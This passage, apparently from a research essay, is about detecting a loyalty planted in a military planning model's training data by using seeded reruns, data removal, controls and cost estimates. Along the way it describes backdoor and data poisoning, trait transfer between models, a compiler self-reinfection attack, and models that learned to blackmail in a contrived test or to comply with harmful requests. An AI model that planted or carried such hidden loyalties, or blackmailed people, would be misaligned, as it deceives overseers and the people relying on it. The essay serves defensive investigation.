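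Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, because they had been lucky with the images in the first half. The observed standard deviation between networks was 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that it would be 0.033 on an unlimited supply of similar images.

The ministry should take this seriously when it compares reruns, because part of the difference between their scores comes from testing each model on only 600 pairs. Jordan's correction amounts to subtracting this noise:

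genuine variance between seeds ≈ observed variance − variance from the limited number of test items

If ten reruns have an observed standard deviation of three points, and the limited number of pairs could produce up to 2.04 points by itself, the standard deviation between seeds is at least √(3² − 2.04²), or 2.2 points. The investigators can also split the 600 pairs in half. If the reruns that favour the faction in one set of 300 also favour it in the other, the difference between seeds is real.

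Jordan found two exceptions to the reassuring result, both relevant to the ministry. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the genuine standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan saw the same increase on other test images unlike the training data and doesn't know why it happens.

The other exception was fine-tuning the large version of BERT to recognise paraphrases. Over 1,000 runs, its genuine standard deviation was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller version, so here the bigger model was the less stable one. (Other researchers have suggested that gentler learning-rate settings reduce this instability.)

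McCoy and colleagues used the smaller version. It was stable on ordinary questions in both studies, but its accuracy on questions about who visited whom ranged from 0% to 66%. Stability on familiar material therefore doesn't extend to the rules a model uses elsewhere, and a loyalty is much more like one of those rules than like average accuracy.

Le and Cao (2026) also doubt that Jordan's conclusion extends beyond accuracy, in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they used software to try to prove that no pixel change smaller than a set size would alter the network's answer. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of images with a successful proof averaged 54% and had a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

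Networks that did well on one half of the digits also did well on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96, so the differences between networks were real. On photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points and the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so more of that variation may be noise.

### Whether larger models agree more

A second argument for stability is that seeds matter less as models grow. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports 50 training runs of language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had an original run and nine new runs from scratch, each with a different seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds. Only two runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size, and their loss jumped suddenly during training. The ministry could recognise a spoiled run like that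 from its logs.

But models with equal scores often gave different answers. Agreement between models trained with different seeds was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured gender bias, which is closer to a disposition, and found large variation. They attribute it to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. The question is still unresolved, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek point to visible outliers in a gender-bias test of Sellam and colleagues' 25 retrained BERTs.

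Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the predictions themselves, using five of the seeds at each size. For any piece of text, a model gives every possible next token s a probability. The difference between two models p and q is their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)]

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 60% and 40%, it is about 0.03 bits. If the second model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.74 bits. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and many pieces of text, and found four phases:

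- Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability.
- Between steps 16 and 256 they become much more alike, because they all learn which words are common.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000 they move sharply apart. They are starting to use context, and each does so in its own way. All of them are still getting better at predicting text.
- After that they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

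The seeds at the largest size included one of the two outliers, so the study may understate how well normal runs agree. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) excluded both outliers in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* and found that models of that size trained with different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Fine-tuning typically changed a model by 0.40 bits per byte, although that figure comes from a different collection of models.

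So larger models differ less between seeds on ordinary text. But these figures are averages, which could easily miss a loyalty. If two models were identical except on one text in a thousand, where they differed by 2 bits per byte, their average difference would be 0.002 bits per byte, far less than the usual gap between seeds.

The agreement is also uneven. Fehlauer and colleagues found that it was strongest for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the". The models agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were less alike at the end of training than at the start. The names of officers and units are rare in web text. Their frequency in the ministry's post-training data might make models trained from different seeds agree on them, but this would have to be tested.

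Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's size affects the data mix at which seeds disagree. When questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two clusters, but runs of the model with 1.5 billion did not. The larger model's runs did split when the share of questions was lower. If this applies to dispositions, a bigger model might learn favouritism reliably from a batch that only sometimes affects a smaller one, and be unpredictable when the batch is smaller. A batch that makes up 1.6% of the data could be large enough for the bigger model to learn favouritism reliably, or small enough that the result depends on the seed.

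### Which random choices remain after a shared checkpoint

The ministry's reruns share their starting weights, so a new seed changes only the order of the data and the answers the model samples in reinforcement learning. If starting weights were the main source of variation, these reruns would agree more than runs with different starting weights.

Studies disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more. Jordan's survey of earlier work cites two studies that found starting weights more important, one of them only at low learning rates, and one that found the opposite. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) trained 15 models to add long numbers, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five data orders. The models' performance varied widely on numbers longer than those in training, and the researchers suspect that both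 starting weights and data order contributed.

Data order alone can be enough to change a model's dispositions. Tartaglini and colleagues' models started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the program grouped and ordered the pictures, yet they fell into two clusters. McCoy and colleagues' runs differed in little besides data order, since the only new weights were in the small final layer. The ministry's runs would also differ in their starting weights if it attached new, randomly initialised parts to the network before post-training.

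Sampling in reinforcement learning and GPU nondeterminism also remain as sources of variation, and the sampling could matter a good deal for favouritism. Suppose that before this stage, one answer in a thousand shows the extra attention to faction officers that the graders reward. If the model writes 800 answers in the first few training steps, there is a 45% chance that none of them shows it. The graders then have no such answer to reward, and the model may settle into another way of earning high marks. If such an answer does come up early, training makes similar answers more likely. The same checkpoint and graders could therefore produce a biased model in one run and a fair one in another.

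To find out which stage matters, the ministry could train three models on the example answers, each with a different data order, then put each through reinforcement learning three times with different sampling seeds. This would produce three groups of three models. If the models within each group resemble one another but the groups differ, the order of the examples decided the outcome. If models within a group differ, the sampling decided it. The nine models wouldn't count as nine independent reruns, because each group shares its earlier training.

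### How far the evidence reaches

The best evidence that the seed can affect which goal a model learns comes from maze agents far smaller than any language model. Detailed comparisons of language models trained from scratch only go up to 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models with 7 billion weights that another team trained with different seeds, but the checkpoints aren't public. Zhao and colleagues' 80 runs per mixture included models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but they randomised part of a finished model instead of training from scratch. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, text prediction or the rule a model applies to unfamiliar cases.

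Evidence about dispositions in larger models comes from post-training experiments with far fewer runs. Jose and Stastny used a model with 70 billion weights. Its misalignment scores varied widely between runs of the same kind, but four or five runs are too few to show whether the scores form clusters. Feng and colleagues did 20 runs and also found wide variation in how often the model admitted failure, but their model was small. None of these experiments measured favouritism towards particular people, which a model might learn either more or less consistently than a general tendency to misbehave.

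This evidence gives the ministry reason to be unsure of p0, but doesn't provide a value for it. Models trained with different seeds differ most when the training data fits more than one rule and the test goes beyond that data. Both conditions hold for the planning model if duties and faction were correlated in its training examples. If the ministry finds many examples in which officers outside the faction held the more important posts and got the better answers, it has more reason to expect its clean reruns to agree.

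## Whether leaving out the suspected material recreates training without tampering

Leaving out the one batch the investigators suspect recreates training without tampering only if nobody tampered with anything else. Otherwise, ten reruns without that batch can agree with one another and still mislead the ministry, because all ten may include tampering that nobody has found.

### Tampering that stays in

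The records may not list everything the model trained on. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends tamper-proof logs of all training data, but its author suspects that leading AI companies do much less than this and can't even reliably stop someone from swapping an audited model for another.

If unlogged examples are in a file that the training program still loads, every rerun will include them, and the favouritism may return even when the batch is left out. If someone has since deleted the file, the clean rerun will lack both those examples and the batch, and investigators will wrongly blame the batch for the favouritism. Reference reruns would expose that mistake, because they would probably produce even-handed models too.

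A rerun also inherits everything in its starting checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If someone had poisoned the planning model's pretraining data, the 600 pairs might not reveal the poisoning in a checkpoint that can't yet plan well.

How far back the rerun starts therefore matters. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini models seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT, the training on example answers), not from reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other model families, but if it held for the planning model, repeating only the reinforcement learning would leave most of its dispositions in place. The safest starting point is a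 checkpoint from before the suspect had access to anything, which may be much earlier than the batch.

The training may also have involved other models. Suppose an earlier planning model wrote 50,000 of the 246,000 reviewed examples and also scored answers during reinforcement learning. If that earlier model already favoured the faction, the new model could learn favouritism from its answers or scores, with or without the batch.

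A trait can spread this way without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for it happened to favour answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and some of the models' answers went into later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. To stop the habit in training, the company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data.

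*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how traits can pass from one model to another through data that look harmless and never mention those traits. So investigators should choose what to remove by its source as well as its content.

### The compiler that reinfected itself

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. A *compiler* turns source code, which people can read, into a program a computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that let him in as any user.

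Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted that alteration. So Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source, because compiling the clean source with the compromised compiler produced another compromised compiler. A clean rerun has the same weakness if a compromised earlier model writes the examples or does the grading.

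The remedy is to rebuild with an independent tool. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops an idea he traces to a 1998 post by Henry Spencer. The investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should do the same job as the original, although its machine code may differ because a different compiler produced it. The investigator then compiles the same source code again with this new compiler. If the second result is bitwise identical to the original compiler, the source code accurately describes the original. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be fully trustworthy, as long as its faults don't affect this result.

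Wheeler also recommends first compiling the compiler's source code with the original compiler, to check that it can reproduce itself. He stresses that a match at this stage doesn't prove the compiler is free of malicious code, since a compromised compiler reproduces itself too.

The ministry can use the first half of this remedy by having independent people, or another developer's model, rewrite the answers and do the grading. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* provides evidence that this can work. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from OLMo, a family of open models. When a larger Gemini model had written the answers, Flash picked up that model's tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. These tendencies mostly went away when other developers' models had answered the same requests.

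The second half of the remedy doesn't apply to AI models. Two sound compilers given the same source code should produce compilers that behave alike, so a mismatch is suspicious. But honest graders have different tastes and will train different models, so the ministry would have to compare how several models behave. A model from another developer could also have quirks of its own.

### Removing the right documents

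Even if the logs contain all of the tampering, investigators still have to identify it. In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested how well this works on OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes OLMo's training data and intermediate checkpoints, which it says lets researchers isolate the cause of a behaviour by experiment instead of guessing afterwards.

They began with a case where they knew the answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and trained a model on all 12,000. The model then gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of test questions that had nothing to do with finance. Next, they used several methods to rank the documents by how much each had probably contributed to those answers, removed the top 6,000 and retrained.

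| How they chose 6,000 documents to remove | Bad documents among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradients (how each document pushes the weights) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of internal activity) | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model that read each document | 5,837 | 0% |
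| Known source | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing all or nearly all of the bad documents worked perfectly. The gradient method removed more bad documents than the method based on internal activity but had much less effect, so the effect doesn't depend only on how many are removed.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found that some bad examples affect a model much more than others. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the greatest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%. Each test used 12 training runs with different seeds.

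Training on 5% of the bad examples, about 300, was enough to restore roughly the full rate. If that carried over to the planning model, investigators who found 95% of the poisoned examples might see no improvement. But Paulo and colleagues trained on bad examples alone, whereas the poisoned examples that investigators missed would be mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, the language model missed 163 bad documents, but the retrained model still gave no misaligned answers.

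Rosser and Lee then turned to behaviours that nobody had planted. They trained the OLMo 3 checkpoint from just before the example-answer stage on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the full set, and chose seven behaviours to study:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- leaning towards the views of China's Communist Party
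- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked all the documents, removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and asked it 100 test questions. They compared the results with those from a model retrained after removing the same number of documents at random.

On most of these behaviours, including the China-friendly lean, targeted removal did little better than random removal. The model told users that their feelings were valid just as often after 10% of all documents, chosen to target this behaviour, were removed, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing bold markers from the training documents didn't reduce the model's use of bold type either. One removal did seem to stop the model citing ethical frameworks,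 but that retraining had gone badly, and the model behaved as if that stage of training had hardly happened.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the documents that seemed most responsible reduced it, and training only on programming problems didn't produce it at all. When the researchers added the suspected documents to the programming problems, refusal came back. The ministry could copy this last step by adding the batch to unrelated training data and testing whether favouritism appears.

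The other behaviours all appeared to some extent in models trained only on programming problems. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Each behaviour could come from faint influences spread across the whole dataset rather than any small part of it. Or the model could have learned the behaviours earlier, as part of learning how an AI assistant acts, and almost any training in the assistant's role brings them out.

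They lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3. Its midtraining, on 100 billion tokens, already included a lot of assistant-style text. When they made the earlier checkpoint begin its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening, most of the behaviours became more frequent without further training, though refusal didn't. They also repeated the removal for two behaviours on an even earlier checkpoint, from before midtraining, where it worked somewhat better. They say more work is needed to confirm the explanation.

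The experiment was a scaled-down version of real training. It used little data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, through a method called LoRA that takes little compute. The resulting model gave a usable assistant-style answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the institute's finished version. Some of the apparent change in behaviour may only reflect the model learning to stay on the subject.

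Removal has also worked on a behaviour nobody planned, so Rosser and Lee's negative results don't hold for every accidental behaviour. OLMo 2 had learned to comply with certain harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this from *preference data*, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to rank 378,000 such examples. Removing the top 30,000 and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing everything from the four worst models cut the behaviour by 84%.

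The planning model could resemble either case. If it learned to give one obscure faction special treatment from one odd batch of examples, the case would be much like the reckless financial advice, and removing the batch should end the special treatment. But if the model treats faction officers well because they hold the senior posts and it has learned to write like a deferential staff officer, the case would be more like the China-friendly lean, and removing 4,000 examples might change nothing.

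### When the favouritism survives

If a model retrained without the suspected batch still favours the faction, that doesn't prove the batch had no effect on the original model. A second cause may have been enough to produce the loyalty on its own, or the investigators may have removed the wrong material or too little of it.

In Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini's doubts about the date, either of two parts of the training data could produce the doubts. Of the 10,000 requests, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers to those 734, and answers from another developer's model for the rest, was enough to produce the doubts. But removing the 734 requests and using Gemini's answers to the other 9,266 barely reduced the doubts, so someone who tested the 734 only by removing them would have wrongly concluded that they were harmless.

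Blackmail had even more possible causes. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 requests, less than 1% of the training mixture, made it more common.

Doubt about the removal also weakens the evidence from a rerun. In the earlier example where p0 could be anything, the chance of tampering was 17% before any rerun and fell to 13% if one clean rerun still had the loyalty. That assumed the clean rerun contained no tampering. Suppose instead that, if there was tampering, there is an even chance that enough of it remains to produce the loyalty 90% of the time. The average of p0 is 0.5, so with tampering the loyalty survives with probability:

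0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

If the loyalty survives, that then leaves the chance of tampering at 17%. If it vanishes, the chance is 15%, slightly lower than before, because leftover tampering would usually have preserved it. Either way, the ministry has paid for a training run and learned almost nothing about the suspect. It would do better to make the removal more thorough before paying for more reruns.

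If the loyalty survives the retraining, the investigators can remove more in stages. They could leave out everything else that the uploader's account touched, then replace the answers and scores that came from earlier models, then start from an older checkpoint. If the favouritism disappears at one of these steps, and does so again with other seeds, that step removed something that contributed to it.

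### When the favouritism disappears

If the favouritism reliably disappears when the model is retrained without the suspected batch, the batch contributed to it. That doesn't prove sabotage, because the batch could have had this effect without anyone intending it.

OpenAI's goblins came from a reward that the company had set up itself, though nobody wanted goblins. In the OLMo 2 case, many of the worst examples marked compliance with a harmful request as preferred and a refusal as rejected. A saboteur might have swapped the labels in the same way, but Goodfire takes the swaps to be systematic labelling errors. Swapping them back reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%.

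Evidence of intent has to come from outside the rerun. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker has to get into the training process from outside, which leaves traces in access logs, in the data, in the weights and in the record of who changed which code. The ministry can start by checking whose account uploaded the batch, whether its owner had used the review procedure before, and how the batch bypassed it. However, logs identify an account rather than the person using it, and that person may have stolen an engineer's credentials, as foreign operatives do in the opening scenario of Banerjee and Aarne's report.

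Knowing who wrote, chose or edited the exercises can help distinguish the hurried instructor from the saboteur. If the batch is a complete term's exercises from the staff college's archive, written before anyone planned to train the model, the innocent explanation looks plausible. It looks much less plausible if someone picked out the exercises with faction officers in them, or rewrote only the answers to those exercises to make them more thorough.

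Signs of concealment would be stronger evidence still. The uploader might have described the batch falsely, altered its dates, or added examples whose only apparent purpose was to make the model look fair in an audit. An employee might say they had built a secretly loyal model for research and its transcripts had leaked into the training data, but the essay's author doubts that this excuse would survive scrutiny. The ministry could check it easily, because a real research project would have left plans, approvals and colleagues who remembered it.

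Someone can also try to plant a loyalty without affecting the model. Messages might prove that an officer uploaded the batch to help the faction, while the reruns show that the model would have favoured the faction anyway. The officer would still have attempted sabotage, and the ministry's training recipe would be faulty even without the batch.

### Leaving material out fairly

A clean rerun should differ from the reference reruns only in the suspected material. If the investigators simply delete 4,000 examples, the new model gets slightly less training and loses 4,000 unusually thorough answers. The smaller amount of training may not matter much, since Paulo and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated some of the remaining examples to make up for those they had removed. Losing the thorough answers could matter more, because the whole style of the model's plans might change.

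Matched replacement deals with both problems. The investigators replace each example in the batch with a harmless one at the same place in the training order, with a similar request, the same length and an equally thorough answer. The simplest way is to keep the exercises and assign the officers' names and units at random, with each faction appearing as often as it does in the reviewed examples. If the answers might also carry the favouritism, someone independent should rewrite them too.

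But replacing the suspected material can also remove behaviour that came from elsewhere in training. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced Gemini's answers to the 734 date requests with another developer's, the model stopped doubting the date, although deleting the same requests had hardly any effect. The most likely reason is that the new answers taught the model to accept the date, and this outweighed what it learned from the rest of its training. Similarly, a replacement batch with many examples of fair treatment could remove favouritism that came from the graders, and the investigators would wrongly blame the batch they had replaced.

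The right version depends on how the data was tampered with. If someone added 4,000 examples, training without tampering means training without them, so deletion recreates it more closely. If someone doctored 4,000 genuine examples, the investigators should restore the originals. If they don't know which happened, they should try both. A loyalty that remains after deletion but not after replacement probably has another cause in the recipe.

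They should also measure drift with a control run that removes 4,000 random reviewed examples instead of the batch. Without it, they could credit removing the batch with a change that removing other examples would also cause. Rosser and Lee's gradient method cut misaligned answers by about a third, from 18.72% to 12.15%, but removing documents at random cut them to 13.94%. If the ministry replaces the batch rather than deleting it, the control should replace its 4,000 examples in the same way.

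For training code, the investigators go back to the last version that someone other than the suspect reviewed. Suppose the suspect added a line that shows the model certain examples ten times, and colleagues have since fixed several bugs. Going back to the old version would also undo the fixes, so the clean rerun would differ for reasons unrelated to the suspect. The investigators should therefore reapply the later changes that passed review. They should use the resulting code for the clean reruns, and the same code plus the suspicious line for the reference reruns.

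### Testing the batch and the guidance together

Besides the batch, the ministry has found one other possible cause, the ambiguous phrase "the responsible command" in its guidance. If the investigators test only the batch, they can't tell how much depends on that wording.

A *two-by-two design* tests both the batch and the guidance. The investigators train models with the batch in or out, and with the guidance as written or clarified to refer to "the officer whose post covers the operation, whatever that officer's unit or associates". For the clarified versions, the graders have to use the new guidance too, and someone has to correct any example answers that followed the old wording, or the ambiguity will remain in the data. Each combination needs several runs with different seeds.

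If every cause worked every time, the results would fall into one of these patterns:

| What causes the favouritism | Batch in, guidance as written | Batch out, guidance as written | Batch in, guidance clarified | Batch out, guidance clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The batch alone | Biased | Fair | Biased | Fair |
| The ambiguity alone | Biased | Biased | Fair | Fair |
| Either one is enough | Biased | Biased | Biased | Fair |
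| Both together | Biased | Fair | Fair | Fair |

The second column is an ordinary clean rerun, which removes the batch and leaves the guidance unchanged. If the resulting models are biased, the ambiguous guidance may be the only cause, or the batch may also have been enough to cause the bias on its own. Only the third column, which keeps the batch and clarifies the guidance, can distinguish these possibilities. If its models are fair, the batch can't produce the favouritism without the ambiguous wording. If they are biased, the batch was sufficient by itself, and relying on the first clean rerun would have wrongly cleared a saboteur.

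A fair clean rerun is ambiguous too. The batch might have been enough to plant the loyalty under any guidance, or it might have worked only because the guidance allowed it. Research on insecure code offers a parallel to the second possibility. Training on such code can make a model misbehave generally, but Paulo and colleagues recount that this didn't happen when the training examples stated that the code was for educational purposes.

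The fourth column, with the batch removed and the guidance clarified, shows whether anything else causes the bias. If those models are biased, the investigators need to examine the graders, the starting checkpoint and the rest of the data. If even the models in the first column are unbiased, either the original model was biased by chance or the records are incomplete.

Real results will be less tidy. Suppose that, after enough runs, these shares of models favour the faction:

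| | Guidance as written | Guidance clarified |
|---|---|---|
| Batch in | 90% | 40% |
| Batch out | 30% | 5% |

Each cause has some effect alone, but the two together do more than their separate effects would suggest. If they worked independently, a model would be fair only if it escaped both, and the expected share of biased models with both present would be:

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.56

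(Dividing by 0.95 avoids counting the 5% background rate twice.) The actual share is 90%, so either the ambiguous guidance or the batch seems to have made the other more effective.

The ministry can't use these figures to divide the blame into percentages. Removing the batch lowers the share of biased models by 60 points and clarifying the guidance lowers it by 50, but doing both lowers it by only 85. An officer accused of sabotage could truthfully say that most models would have been fair if the ministry had written its guidance properly, and the ministry could truthfully reply that most would have been fair without the batch. The ministry has to fix both to prevent the favouritism from coming back, because fixing only one still leaves at least three models in ten favouring the faction.

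## What reruns cost, and whether cheaper ones will do

A two-by-two test with five runs of each combination takes 20 training runs, and ranking the planning model only against clean reruns takes 19. Whether anyone can afford that many depends mostly on how late in training the suspected change came.

### The price of a training run

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their costs, so most figures are outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, from the electricity used and the chips' loss in value, gave the same total. But Epoch AI inferred the hours largely from xAI's vague public statements, and an error in them would affect both calculations.

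According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after inflation, to hundreds of millions of dollars. An older Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also found that staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. A rerun avoids much of that staff cost because the recipe already exists.

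Smaller models are far cheaper to train. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which cost $2.75 million at $2 an hour per H100. Pretraining and midtraining took about 47 of those days and post-training nine.

A rerun of post-training would take less than nine days, because the team spent much of that time trying out settings. One pass through the example answers took 256 chips 36 hours and cost about $18,000. Reinforcement learning cost much more. The team later extended its best run by 21 days on 224 chips, which adds about $226,000 at the same price per chip-hour.

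Post-training took only 0.2% of the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, an older model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip industry, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

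### A rule for the cost of a set

Reruns only have to repeat the part of training that comes after the suspected change, so a simple rule gives the cost of a set:

cost = n × f × C

The reruns cost n × f × C, where n is the number of reruns, f is the share of the training cost that comes after the change, and C is the cost of a full run. Suppose C is $100 million and n is 19. If the suspected material went in at the start of pretraining, f is 1 and the reruns cost $1.9 billion. If it went in at the start of a post-training stage that accounts for a tenth of the cost, f is 0.1 and they cost $190 million.

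The share has to be a share of the money, not of the calculations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other like this:

cost = calculations / (peak calculations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. Denain and Wu assume a lower figure for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. If reinforcement learning does 10% of the calculations at half the utilisation of everything else, it accounts for 18% of the cost.

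The rule also leaves out grading. With nineteen new models, graders would have to compare 11,400 more pairs of planning answers. If the graders have to be officers who understand supply schedules, getting enough of their time may be harder than getting the chips.

### Time, and the work that reruns displace

A full training run of Grok 4's size, 246 million chip-hours, would take about 100 days on 100,000 H100s. Doing 19 in a row would take more than five years, and doing them all at once would take 1.9 million chips. With f at 0.1, each rerun would take about ten days and the whole series a little over six months. Deterministic settings would make each run slower.

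Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Newer technology can also overtake an investigation. If the investigation takes two years, the ministry will probably have replaced the planning model before anyone knows what was wrong with it.

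Chips used for reruns can't do other work at the same time, so it helps to compare the cost of reruns with what developers already spend. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The last two columns below show the final-run shares multiplied by 19.

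| Company | R&D compute spending over about a year | Share for final runs | 19 full reruns | 19 reruns with f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.8 times the year's spending | 18% of it |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 2.3 times | 23% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.3 times | 43% |

Each company released several models in the period, so rerunning one would cost less than this. Still, 19 full reruns of a company's main model could use up much of a year's research budget, while 19 reruns of post-training would be painful but affordable.

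The largest developers now have far more to spend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $190 million in less than two days and $1.9 billion in about two and a half weeks. A defence ministry that trains its own models is unlikely to have a budget that large, although its models would probably cost less too.

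### Restarting from a trusted checkpoint

If the batch was added during post-training, restarting from the checkpoint just before it is as informative as a full rerun. On deterministic hardware, a full rerun with the same early seed would reproduce that checkpoint, so repeating the earlier months of training would only add expense.

The investigators need more than the weights to restart in the middle of a stage. Many training programs also carry *momentum*, a running total of recent adjustments, from one step to the next. Zhang and colleagues treat the weights and the momentum together as the state of a training run. If the ministry saved only the weights, the first steps after the restart will differ from the original steps for a reason unrelated to the batch.

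Real training runs also have branches. In OLMo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues did two runs in parallel and merged the resulting models. Investigators repeating that stage would have to do both runs and merge the models again. Branches can also save money. The team trained on the example answers with four different learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and had to choose among the results. If the ministry did something similar and kept the rejected models, it already has several models trained on the batch. They aren't quite reference reruns, because their settings differ, but testing them costs very little.

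Restarting from a checkpoint keeps anything planted before it, so if the ministry distrusts its own base model, it has to rerun pretraining, where f is close to 1.

### Training on a sample of the data

A quicker test is to train the trusted checkpoint lightly on a small part of the data, as Rosser and Lee did with OLMo 3. Their models often failed to give a usable answer, so this is a poor match for full training, regardless of whether it can reveal a loyalty.

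Sampling also changes either the size of the batch or its share of the training data. A 1% sample of the ministry's 250,000 examples would contain 2,500, of which about 40 would come from the batch. That may be too few to teach the model anything about the faction. If the investigators keep all 4,000 of the batch's examples and sample only the other data, the batch grows from 1.6% of the training data to 62%, and the model may well learn favouritism that it would not have learned from the original mixture.

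The second version can still help with screening. If a model trained mostly on the batch treats everyone alike, the batch probably didn't cause the favouritism on its own. If the model favours the faction, this shows that the batch can teach favouritism, but not that it did so at 1.6%. Neither result covers reinforcement learning, where graders from the faction could have strengthened a tendency too weak for a light test to detect.

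### Smaller models trained by the same recipe

Developers routinely work out a training recipe on small models before they pay to train a large one. Ettinger and colleagues developed theirs on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to a 32-billion-weight model. The 7-billion-weight model processed nearly four times as many tokens per second on each chip, so full reruns at that size would cost about a quarter as much for the same data.

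The result carries over only if data influences small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. For each size, they measured how well the models predicted six kinds of test text. They then checked whether the datasets that helped or hurt the small models had the same effect on the largest, which had 760 million weights.

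Models with 57 million weights, trained with 1/175 of the compute, tracked the large models closely. At that ratio, the $1.9 billion set of reruns would cost about $11 million. The smallest models, trained with 1/370 of the compute, still tracked the large ones on four of the tests but did poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

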